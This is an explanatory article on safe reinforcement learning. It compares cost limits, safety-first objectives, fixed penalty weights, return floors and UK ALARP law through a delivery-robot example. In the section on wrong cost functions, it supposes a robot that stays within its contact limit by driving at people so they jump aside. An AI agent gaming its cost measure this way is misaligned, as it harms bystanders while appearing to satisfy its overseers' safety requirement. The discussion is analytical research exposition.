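# Limits, targets and maximal safety in safe reinforcement learning

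## Safe reinforcement learning and four ways to write the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent observes its situation (the state), picks an action and receives a number called a reward. The action also helps to determine the situation it faces next. Nobody tells it the correct action. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that could do damage while they learn or once people put them to use. It usually adds a second number, which measures the damage. Researchers disagree about whether the agent should keep that number at an acceptable level or make it as small as possible.

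A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may specify one action for each state or give a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run of the task, and the return is the total reward the agent earns in it. A high return can require giving up reward now. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Bista (2026), gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd earns a high reward immediately, but if the battery is low, the drone earns more over the whole mission by leaving to recharge. Because the return depends partly on chance, researchers compare policies by its expected value, J_R, which is the average over many episodes.

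An agent that only repeats what has worked may never find anything better, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. The simplest scheme picks a random action a small fraction of the time. In a simulator, a bad trial does no harm. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected that simulators would fall short for tasks that involve people and that training would move into the real world, where a bad trial might injure someone.

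"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends specifying the task separately from the harm to avoid. In Safety Gym, the set of test environments it introduced, simulated robots cross rooms that contain danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The reward tracks progress on the task, while a separate cost is 1 at every step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. More generally, a cost is any non-negative number that measures harm or counts unsafe events, and J_C is its expected total per episode. From here on, "safer" means only that a policy has a lower J_C, and maximising safety means minimising J_C.

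### The standard model

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. A CMDP adds a cost function and a limit d, the highest expected cost allowed. (It can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough here.) If r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and the episode ends at step T, then

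J_R = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T] and J_C = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T],

and the problem is to find the policy with the highest J_R among those with J_C ≤ d. Many papers discount later steps, which changes the arithmetic but not the issues.

The environment does not determine the limit d. Safety Gym provides cost functions but leaves the system's designer to choose the limit. In its successor, Safety Gymnasium, a common choice is 25, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO*. The limit applies to average cost, so with d = 3, an episode with a cost of 6 is acceptable if another has a cost of 0. Setting d = 0 rules out this kind of offsetting, because cost cannot be negative and can therefore average zero only if unsafe events have zero probability.

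### One robot, four goals

Suppose a delivery robot chooses at the start of each trip whether to stay parked, take a slow route around a market square, or take a fast route through the middle. Let an episode be a block of 100 trips and the cost be the number of minor contacts, such as brushing against someone's bag.

| Choice on every trip | Expected return J_R | Expected cost J_C |
|---|---|---|
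| Park | 0 | 0 |
| Slow route | 6 | 1 |
| Fast route | 10 | 5 |

The robot may also choose at random, and then its return and cost are weighted averages of these rows. If it takes the fast route with probability p and the slow route otherwise, its return is 6 + 4p and its cost is 1 + 4p.

There are at least four ways to tell this robot what to do about contacts.

| Goal | In symbols | What the robot does |
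|---|---|---|
| Limit | maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d | with d = 3, takes the two routes equally often: return 8, cost 3 |
| Safety-first objective | minimise J_C, then maximise J_R among the minimisers | parks: return 0, cost 0 |
| Fixed weight | maximise J_R − wJ_C | fast for w below 1, slow for w between 1 and 6, parked for w above 6 |
| Range | keep J_C between a lower and an upper value | with a range of 2 to 4, any policy whose cost falls inside it |

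**The limit.** With d = 3 the robot can take the fast route on half its trips, since 1 + 4 × ½ = 3, and it earns 8. It could also reach a cost of 3 by taking the fast route on 60% of trips and parking for the rest, but that earns only 6. Choosing at random like this is typical of optimal policies in CMDPs. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a result of Feinberg and Shwartz that, with a single limit and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Engineers may still dislike this. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that a randomised policy is hard to explain and hard to hold anyone accountable for. A robot that had to take the same route on every trip would choose the slow one, earn 6, and use only one of its three permitted contacts.

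The same post has a two-state example in which the best policy depends on where the agent tends to start. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, or move right for a task reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 on both. The safety score must average at least zero. If at most half the starts are on the left, the agent can always move. If three quarters are, it has to stay put in two thirds of the episodes that start there. A limit on the average therefore allows harmful episodes if enough harmless ones offset them.

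Under the **safety-first objective**, the best policy is the one with the highest return among those that tie for the lowest cost. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, for any number of rewards in order of priority. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree. Parking is the only choice with a cost of zero, so the robot parks, and it would still park if the slow route earned 6,000.

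The safety-first objective and a zero limit pick the same policy when zero cost is possible, but they differ when it is not. Suppose the robot must make its deliveries, so it cannot stay parked. No remaining policy meets a zero limit, so the constrained problem has no solution, but the safety-first objective still picks the slow route, which has a cost of 1. Skalse and colleagues count this as an advantage because the designer need not know beforehand what level of safety the environment allows.

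Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) proved in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that, in finite problems with discounting, a strict priority ordering always has an optimal policy that needs no randomness and is optimal from every starting state. With a limit, the optimal policy may need randomness or depend on the starting state, as the coin toss and the two-state example show.

In practice, the two goals are less distinct than the formulas suggest. The definition in Skalse and colleagues includes a tolerance, so a policy passes the first round if it comes within a small amount of the best. With a tolerance of one contact, the robot leaves its parking spot for the slow route. The tolerance acts as a limit measured from the best attainable cost rather than from zero. Experiments with *LexiSafe* (2026), a method that learns from recorded data and puts safety before performance, report cost as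 a fraction of a target threshold and compare returns among the agents that count as safe.

**A fixed weight** subtracts w units of return for every contact, so parking scores 0, the slow route 6 − w and the fast route 10 − 5w. The fast route scores highest when w is below 1, the slow route when w is between 1 and 6, and parking when w is above 6. The half-and-half policy is the best one within the limit of 3, but no value of w makes it the only top scorer. At w = 1 both routes score 5, but so does every mixture of them, so a learning algorithm could settle on the fast route every time and break the limit.

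Szepesvári explains why this is general. When the best constrained policy has to randomise, even the ideal weight makes it tie with infinitely many others, which are not guaranteed to respect the limit. Two later papers, *ReLOAD* (2023) and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight is always enough to enforce a limit. *ReLOAD* notes an exception for extreme limits, as in the robot example, where a weight above 6 has the same effect as a zero limit and a weight below 1 has the same effect as no limit. The usual remedy is to keep adjusting the weight, which is then called a multiplier, during training.

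A fixed weight does worse when random mixtures are not allowed. Suppose there is also a middle route with return 7.5 and cost 3, and the robot must choose one route for good. Under a limit of 3 the middle route is now the best choice, but no weight selects it, because the fast route beats it below w = 1, the slow route beats it above w = 1, and both beat it at w = 1. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a one-variable version in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If one minimises cos x + w sin x instead, any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is stricter than the limit requires. They attribute this to the weight setting a rate of exchange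 between harm and performance rather than a level of harm.

Sometimes, though, people do know the rate of exchange. If the operator is confident that a contact does damage worth two units of return, then w = 2, the slow route is right, and a limit would add nothing. Ramirez and colleagues accept weights for preferences of this kind but object to them for requirements that are not negotiable. A very large weight can also stand in for the safety-first objective, but how large depends on the task, so no single weight enforces strict priority in every environment. Parking this robot takes a weight above 6, and if the slow route earned 60, it would take a weight above 60.

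**The range.** A two-sided target says that a measure should neither exceed one value nor fall below another. This is odd for contacts, because with a range of 2 to 4 the slow route fails for bumping into too few people. A range makes more sense for quantities that nobody wants to push to either extreme, which is how Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) use it in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. One of their examples is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. Their agent chooses among actions at random, with probabilities that bring the expected totals inside the permitted set, rather than maximising anything. Usually many policies qualify. For the robot, they include the even mix of routes and the inferior mix of parking and the fast route. The range alone does not determine which policy is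 preferable, so Dima and colleagues use further safety criteria to choose among those that qualify.

### When a limit acts as a target

Whether a limit amounts to an instruction to cause a certain amount of harm depends on the task. If the robot's limit is raised from 3 contacts to 7, it takes the fast route every time, because that route involves 5 contacts and no other route earns more reward. The formula doesn't reward the robot for making the two additional contacts that the limit allows.

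The best return the robot can earn rises by 6 per permitted contact until d = 1, then by 1 per contact until d = 5, and then stays constant. These slopes, 6 and 1, are the weights at which the best policy changed above. The limit is binding up to d = 5, meaning that the best policy reaches it exactly, because more contacts would increase the return. Beyond that, the limit is slack. A limit is therefore a one-sided target. Any amount of harm below it is acceptable, and it holds harm at the chosen level only while more harm would improve task performance. If better sensors cut the fast route's contacts from 5 to 2, the old limit of 3 would stop binding, and the robot's contacts would settle at 2 with d unchanged.

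A slack limit can also permit avoidable contacts. Suppose a second fast route also earns 10, but at a cost of 6.5. Under a limit of 7 both routes are optimal and the robot may take either, although the first would spare people 1.5 contacts without reducing the reward. Only the first route would be optimal under the safety-first objective, or under a weighted objective with any positive weight on cost.

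Whether that indifference is a fault depends on whether a system can be safe enough. Ray and colleagues think it generally can, and that past a certain point a lower cost no longer makes it meaningfully safer. Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits for things like wear or battery use, but hold that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Minor contacts fall somewhere between wear and catastrophic failure, which is partly why the robot is a useful test case.

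The example leaves out three further disputes by giving the robot's numbers in advance. The first is whether learning requires some allowance for harm, since a real robot would have to find out how often the fast route leads to contacts, perhaps by driving it. The second is how much completed work strict limits sacrifice. If a brush against a bag hardly matters, the parked robot would be an extreme case of an over-cautious policy, one that gives up task performance without a worthwhile gain in safety, but only experiments can show how much work is lost in less artificial settings. The third is what to count. Contacts per 100 trips may be the wrong measure, because an average can look fine while the worst episodes, which a measure called tail cost picks out, are terrible. A robot can also satisfy one form of constraint and fail another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement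 Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms, including the expected total used here, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and a bound that must hold at every step.

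## The case for a limit on harm

Ray and colleagues proposed that researchers who study safe exploration all work on the same problem, maximising return subject to limits on cost, but they did not recommend a particular algorithm. Most of their argument is against folding harm into the reward, and it would support the safety-first objective equally well, since that also keeps cost separate from reward. They gave only a few sentences to the further premise that favours a limit over making harm as small as possible, which is that past some point, reducing harm does not make a system more usefully safe.

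### Separating safety from the task

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so a designer who wants a robot to avoid people must decide how much reward to subtract for a collision. Ray and colleagues think this conflates the robot's task with what it must not do.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer subtracts 1.5 units from the return for each contact. The slow route then scores 4.5 and the fast route 2.5, so the robot takes the slow route. Now the company decides that deliveries are worth twice as much, which raises the returns to 12 for the slow route and 20 for the fast one. With the same penalty, the fast route now scores higher, by 12.5 to 10.5, and contacts rise from 1 to 5 although nobody has changed their mind about contacts. Under a limit of 3 contacts, the robot would split its trips evenly between the routes both before and after the change.

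OpenAI's announcement of the test environments, *Safety Gym* (2019), makes the same point with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

Ray and colleagues also reject definitions of safety based only on return, such as a minimum return or a cap on its variance. A robot that knocked someone over on every trip could have a very steady return. They also don't accept reversibility as a general definition of safety. By that definition, an agent is safe if it can always get back to where it was. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for some robots, but it forbids good irreversible actions, such as a delivery robot handing over a parcel, along with bad ones.

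### The trouble with a fixed weight

According to Ray and colleagues, no invertible map connects a desired level of safety to the correct penalty weight, or at least none that a designer could check before training. For the delivery robot, a weight of 1 is compatible with any cost from 1 to 5. Even without ties, a designer can't predict the effect of a weight without knowing the return and cost of the available policies, which training is supposed to find out. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

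The usable range of penalty weights varies between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 in five simulated environments to find the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. Some of this variation may only reflect the units in which each environment measures reward, but a designer choosing a weight has to account for those units too.

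This matters less when trials are easy to run, as in a simulator, where a designer can test eight weights and keep the best. An algorithm that enforces a limit also has to search for the right weight, but does so during training. The advantage of a limit is that it is expressed in terms of harm, so anyone can compare it with the harm the agent later causes.

Ramirez and colleagues favour constraints, but they accept that fixed penalties fit standard training methods, often work well enough, and suit quantities for which nobody can name a clear threshold. They also accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve in deep learning, where the algorithm must estimate the constraint from samples and may oscillate or diverge. But they dispute that the convenience of penalties justifies turning a firm requirement into a trade-off.

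Ray and colleagues' second complaint about fixed weights concerns training. A well-chosen weight makes the best policy safe, but an agent that is still learning has not yet found that policy. They therefore measure the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Their episodes last 1,000 steps and their limit is a cost of 25 per episode, so a training run whose average episode stays within the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

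They write that constraints solve this problem too, provided that the agent satisfies them while it explores. But as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, the condition J_C ≤ d defines which policies are acceptable without giving the agent a way to stay within them as it learns. The usual algorithm raises the multiplier λ when cost exceeds the limit, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy will violate the limit if λ reacts too slowly. A robot whose multiplier starts at zero could easily bump into more people in its first week than one with a large fixed penalty.

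An adjustable weight still has some merit because it can change across episodes. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the average multiplier peaked within the first three episodes in four of the environments and around the tenth in the other, then declined slowly.

### When less harm stops mattering

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, and that the limit d should be set at that point. This is their stated reason for preferring constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which also keeps task and safety separate but has no standard equivalent of the limit.

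On a strict reading of the premise, reducing cost below the saturation point prevents no further harm, which someone could establish by studying the harm alone. On a looser reading, it prevents some harm, but too little to justify the lost performance. That judgement depends on how much performance is at stake, so the limit is no longer independent of the task. If deliveries became twice as valuable, a designer reasoning this way might well allow more contacts. The looser reading is often sensible, but it gives up part of the separation that Ray and colleagues wanted.

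Battery use fits the strict reading well. Suppose the robot needs 10% of its charge to get home from anywhere on its round, and the operator wants another 10% in reserve for detours. Finishing the day with 40% rather than 30% then makes nobody safer. It saves electricity, but electricity is an ordinary running cost and can go into the reward.

**Wear on a joint** is close to this if the operator replaces the joint every year and knows how much wear it can take. Joints vary, though, so less wear will usually make an early failure slightly less likely, and this benefit shrinks without quite reaching zero. Strictly, the operator needs to estimate how much performance the robot would lose by driving more gently. But few people would ask for that estimate once the remaining chance of failure is small enough and a failure would only strand the robot.

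For light contact with furniture, whether the harm saturates depends on what the designer measures. If a touch below a certain force leaves no mark, then force has a saturation point. The number of scratches has no such point, because the fourth scratch is about as bad as the third. A limit of three scratches per hundred trips may still be reasonable, but only because avoiding those three would take too much time. Saturation is also irrelevant to the contacts in the market square, where the choice between taking the slow route and parking depends on how much damage a contact does compared with the value of the deliveries.

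For injury to a person, the strict premise fails. Going from two injuries per million trips to one spares somebody an injury, and so does going from one to none. Ray and colleagues themselves write that robots should never injure people while exploring, which amounts to a zero limit. A positive limit might still be defensible if, for example, the robots carry medicine and grounding them would hurt more people than they injure. But this defence depends on what would be lost by reducing injuries further, and critics who think no rate of catastrophic harm is acceptable would reject it.

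So saturation seems to hold when the failure point is known and the system can stay clear of it. When each unit of cost is itself a harm, a limit above zero needs a separate argument about what would be lost by reducing the cost further.

The evaluation rules in "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also take account of cost below the limit. If two agents respect the limit, earn the same return and train for equally long, the one with the lower cost rate ranks higher. Ray and colleagues considered counting only the cost above the limit but decided against it, because a lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. This is hard to reconcile with strict saturation and fits better with treating the limit as a minimum standard, where less harm is still preferable even after it is met.

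### The precedent from engineering

Ray and colleagues also appeal to systems safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex systems, and cite NASA's safety requirements among other sources. They say that making a system safe means in practice avoiding the circumstances that lead to harm, called hazards, and that a constraint is a natural way to express this requirement.

Achiam's *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the vocabulary that nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers share. A loss is harm that actually occurs. A hazard is a condition likely to lead to a loss if nobody controls it. Risk combines the severity and frequency of incidents, and a safety requirement is a condition the system must meet before engineers consider the risk controlled. For the delivery robot, a hurt pedestrian would be a loss, and driving fast within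 a metre of someone would be a hazard. The requirement might be that the robot slows to walking pace near people. In a CMDP, the cost function marks the hazard and d sets the required level.

This is good support for writing safety requirements down separately and in a checkable form, but weaker support for any particular positive limit. Engineers derive their requirements from hazard analysis, with reviews and verification at later stages, whereas Ray and colleagues used d = 25 in all eighteen of their constrained environments. That value was reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it was not based on an analysis of losses.

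Engineers also look beyond one agent's costs and treat safety as a property of the whole system, because risks can come from interactions between parts that each work correctly. Achiam describes their rules as "written in blood" and thinks AI safety researchers have mostly ignored engineers' experience. Achiam also says that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure works, but not whether a system is safe to deploy.

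### What if the cost function is wrong?

Suppose the delivery robot has contact sensors and its cost function counts the contacts they register. The robot could stay within its limit by driving straight at people so that they jump aside. The safety-first objective would not rule this out, since it selects the policy with the fewest registered contacts, and that policy might also drive at people.

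Ray and colleagues raise the objection that their own proposal to use constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". In AI safety, the alignment problem is getting an agent to behave as its user intends, and much of the difficulty lies in writing a reward function that captures the intention. Constrained reinforcement learning needs a reward function and usually a cost function as well, and a designer can get either wrong.

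They reply that constraints need not be written by hand, because the methods researchers already had for learning rewards from human demonstrations and preferences can also learn costs. They also conjecture that constraints will make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents will meet them more robustly. For example, a cost for hitting people is relevant whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads.

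The first part of the reply shows that constraints are compatible with learning from people, but it does not show that they make the problem smaller. Achiam later gave a supporting example. Even the best constrained algorithm will not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice if nobody has first assembled correct medical data and a way to test the answers. The claim about transfer is more interesting because researchers have since been able to test it.

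### Do learned constraints transfer?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints, roughly, from behaviour that an expert avoided even though it would have earned more reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to simulated behaviour and to recordings of people walking around an obstacle. They argue that a simple reward plus a few hard constraints often describes such behaviour more compactly than one complicated reward. Their argument supports the division into "do"s and "don't"s that Ray and colleagues proposed.

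However, the demonstrations alone do not separate the reward from the constraint. A driver who never uses an alley may dislike it or be forbidden to enter it, and the driving looks the same either way. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, so these methods generally assume that the reward is known. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) drops this assumption and tries to infer both a task reward and a leftover constraint that does not depend on the task.

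*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that constraints learned from a simulated legged robot transferred well to a copy with two legs disabled and to a different robot whose task was to move in a circle. Both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two rival learning methods transferred poorly. Robots trained with them earned less reward than robots trained without any constraints, apparently because the constraints ruled out too much, so a learned constraint can make a policy over-cautious.

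*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) describes a test on grids with penalised squares. Two agents each received 50 demonstrations on the same grid, but one also carried over what it had learned from 50 demonstrations on another grid. That agent learned faster and performed better, but it had twice as much data in total. The test also compared transfer with learning from scratch, so it does not directly test the conjecture that constraints transfer better than rewards.

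*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows why a constraint learned from one vehicle may not transfer to another. An expert driving through a forest avoids the trees, but also every position and speed from which a crash is unavoidable. The two can't be told apart from demonstrations, because a good driver never enters either. Qadri and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the learned constraint is the larger set, which depends on how well the vehicle steers and stops.

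They tested this with two simulated vehicles, one more agile than the other, and about 200 pairs of start and goal positions around a round obstacle. The learned constraints roughly matched the computed sets, and the less agile vehicle had the larger one. A constraint learned from a vehicle that can turn or stop almost instantly should therefore suit a less agile one, but a constraint learned from the less agile vehicle would keep the agile one needlessly far from the obstacle. The written rule "do not strike a human" would apply to either robot, but a learner may extract something closer to "keep as far from humans as this robot needs to" from demonstrations.

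Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several vehicles and forbidding only what all of those constraints forbid. Earlier work found that learned rewards, like constraints, can transfer when the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on those findings by choosing the dynamics so that fewer demonstrations are needed.

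*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between a learned cost function and a learned correction to the reward, which amounts to a penalty on unsafe states. Earlier experiments had found that the simpler correction works just as well in the environment where the agent learned it. Yue and colleagues examined how the two compare in other environments.

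They give a small example, with numbers added here. One path earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and a safe path earns 1. The expert takes the safe path, and the learner explains this with a correction of −1.5 for the unsafe state, which lowers the first path's score to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. After the same correction, the unsafe path still scores 1, so the agent takes it. The same difficulty arose when the company doubled the value of its deliveries. A learned rule forbidding the unsafe state would have kept the agent on the safe path. A correction of −10 would have worked too, but the demonstrations could be explained without one that large.

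Yue and colleagues then ran four pairs of grid environments. In each pair, the second grid had a larger reward at the goal (2, 7, 7 or 15 instead of 1) and twice the chance of a random move. With the transferred corrections, agents entered forbidden cells in the new grids. With the transferred cost functions, their costs fell towards zero and their rewards approached the expert's. This is fairly good evidence for the conjecture about transfer, although the grids were small and the task was always to reach a goal.

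The results give less support to the idea that constraints are easier to learn. Yue and colleagues' bound on the data needed is larger for cost functions by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to each later step. This factor is 100 when γ = 0.9. The corrections also converged faster in the original grids.

The safety guarantee covers only state-action pairs that are unsafe in both environments, so it does not extend to new kinds of danger. It also requires a hard constraint (d = 0), because with a positive limit an agent can visit a forbidden state and still stay within the limit. Yue and colleagues argue that learned costs are still the better choice in that case, because changes in the reward do not affect them. But the strongest evidence for transfer is for hard constraints, and where an agent can satisfy these completely, a limit of zero and the safety-first objective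 lead to the same policy.

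## The case for reducing harm as far as possible

A company that limits its robot to three contacts per hundred trips accepts up to three contacts in those trips. That may be fine if the contacts only scratch furniture, but Wagner and colleagues hold that no limit above zero is acceptable for a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting someone who works beside it.

Wagner and colleagues also object to how researchers choose the limit d. In their experience, an agent needs a certain amount of violation to make progress: about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on a task where the robot pushes a box, and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit or a circular track. This amount also depends on the algorithm, the neural network and the training settings. If a researcher picks d = 10 because training works at that value, a better algorithm would change the "acceptable" amount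 of harm, although the harm is as bad as before. Wagner and colleagues say this confuses the specification of the problem with a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers tune to make training work.

This is a good objection to using d = 25 in every environment. It is weaker against a limit set outside the training process. If a city licensed delivery robots on condition that they hit no more people than cargo bikes do, the limit would stay the same whichever algorithm the company used. So the case for zero must rest mainly on the claim about catastrophes.

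### What a zero limit requires

Wagner and colleagues start from the requirement that the agent never visits an unsafe state. If c_t is the cost at step t, this means

P(c_t > 0 at some step t) = 0,

and the agent should earn the highest return it can while meeting this condition. Over an endless run, nobody can usually compute that probability, so they replace the condition with J_C = 0, which existing algorithms can handle.

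The replacement is equivalent, because costs are never negative and so cannot offset one another. Discounting later steps, as Wagner and colleagues do, doesn't change this. A collision with a cost of 1 and probability p at step t adds pγ^t to J_C, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. J_C is therefore zero only if p is zero at every step. Conversely, a policy that never causes an unsafe event has a cost of zero in every episode, so its average cost is also zero.

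A zero limit also makes it irrelevant how many points a collision counts for and how steeply to discount, two awkward choices that matter a good deal under a positive limit. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 1,000 adds about 0.00004 to J_C, so an agent could collide at that step in every episode and stay far below a discounted limit of 0.01.

Without discounting, if every unsafe step has a cost of at least 1, the probability of any unsafe event in an episode is at most J_C. A limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at least 99% of episodes are free of unsafe events, while a limit of 25 gives no such guarantee. Small positive limits matter because no finite test can confirm that J_C is exactly zero. A thousand clean episodes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an unsafe event in about 0.3% of episodes. A company that sets d = 0 and checks it by testing is in effect enforcing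 a small, unstated positive limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), also want policies with zero cost where a mistake could be catastrophic, but they doubt that limiting an episode's total cost is the right way to get them. They think such limits suit energy or resource use. When an episode has thousands of steps, a limit near zero is easy to exceed and it is hard to tell which action was responsible, so agents often stop improving or exceed the limit anyway. Zhang and colleagues instead bound the expected future cost from every state the agent visits. Even so, people who aim for zero tend to give the algorithm a positive limit. In these experiments the bound was 0.1, with a cost of 1 for an unsafe step, so a policy could formally satisfy it with a 10% chance of an unsafe event at the next step.

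### Three versions of the position

Someone who wants as little harm as possible could ask for a zero limit, a safety-first objective or a return floor. With a return floor, the designer names the least task performance that would be useful, R_min, and the agent solves

minimise J_C subject to J_R ≥ R_min.

The delivery robot example shows how these differ from each other and from an ordinary limit. Each table entry gives the return and the contacts per hundred trips. "Better sensors" cut the fast route's contacts from 5 to 2, and "bigger crowds" double the contacts on both routes.

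| Goal | Original case | Parking ruled out | Better sensors | Bigger crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero limit | 0, 0 | no solution | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Safety-first objective | 0, 0 | 6, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Return floor of 8 | 8, 3 | 8, 3 | 8, 1.5 | 8, 6 |
| Limit of 3 contacts | 8, 3 | 8, 3 | 10, 2 | 6.5, 3 |

In the original case, a floor of 8 and a limit of 3 lead to the same policy, an even mix of the two routes. After the sensors improve, though, the robot with the floor halves its contacts, while the robot with the limit uses most of the improvement to earn more. The floor therefore appeals to anyone who thinks that progress in technology should go towards safety. But when the crowds grow, the robot with the floor keeps up its deliveries and doubles its contacts. A floor on its own sets no upper limit on harm, so it is a poor fit for the view that catastrophes are never acceptable.

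Shakerinava and colleagues formalize the safety-first objective with what they call the Safety First axiom. Under this axiom, an otherwise safe gamble with a probability ε of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than any prospect that is certain to be safe, however small ε is and however good the rest of the gamble is. The axiom leads to a safety-first objective in which the cost is the probability of an unsafe outcome.

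### A floor under task performance

The best-known tests of the return floor were on a milder problem than accidents. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop robots from jerking. Agents that maximise reward alone often learn to switch their motors between full force in opposite directions, which wastes energy and wears out the machine. Bohez and colleagues minimised effort subject to a floor on return, rather than searching for the right fixed penalty on effort.

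In their method, the multiplier applies to the task instead of the cost. It starts high, because an untrained agent can't do the task yet, and falls once the agent meets the floor, so that training shifts towards reducing cost. They also apply the floor state by state, since a robot that alternates between sprinting and standing still could have an acceptable average speed.

In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stand up. An agent required to earn at least 90% of the maximum reward per step averaged a control effort of 5.6. An agent trained on the task's usual reward, which includes a fixed bonus for low effort, averaged 27.5, and an agent with no such bonus averaged 37.2. All three earned nearly the same reward, so most of the effort by the second and third agents was unnecessary.

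Saving effort was harder when the humanoid had to walk. Effort averaged 21.6, compared with 29.6 under the usual reward, and reward in the second half of the episode was 0.90 instead of 0.99, because walking more slowly takes less effort. The floor held return at 0.9, just as a binding limit holds harm at d.

Bohez and colleagues also had a simulated four-legged robot cross rough ground using as little power as possible. When the minimum speed was set at 0.5 metres per second, the robot went 0.05 metres per second faster than required, and its power penalty averaged 143 watts. They compared this with four fixed weights on the power penalty, with no reward for speed above the target. The robot stood still under the heaviest weight, and under the other three it exceeded the target by at least 0.13 metres per second, with a penalty of at least 251 watts.

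Their last test used a real robot arm, which had to bring a cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. The floor was on visibility, and the quantity to minimise was, in effect, the distance to the target. This floor was equivalent to a limit, since it allowed the cube to be hidden at most 5% of the time. Whether a formulation counts as a floor or a limit depends on which quantity the designer constrains.

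Effort and power are not accidents, and an agent can often reduce them without becoming less useful. The results for the standing humanoid are encouraging for harms of that kind. The walking task is probably a better guide to contacts in a crowded square, where each reduction may mean fewer deliveries.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines a limit with a duty to keep reducing harm below it. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the operator could decline a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

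ALARP is deliberately weighted towards safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company should adopt a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure even if the costs are somewhat higher. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

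HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) adds the ceiling. It divides risks into three regions:

- **Unacceptable:** as a guideline, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Apart from exceptional cases, no benefit justifies a risk this high.
- **Tolerable:** people may accept the risk in return for a benefit, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time.
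- **Broadly acceptable:** a yearly risk of death below about 1 in a million. HSE would not usually ask for more, but employers must still take any further step that is reasonably practicable.

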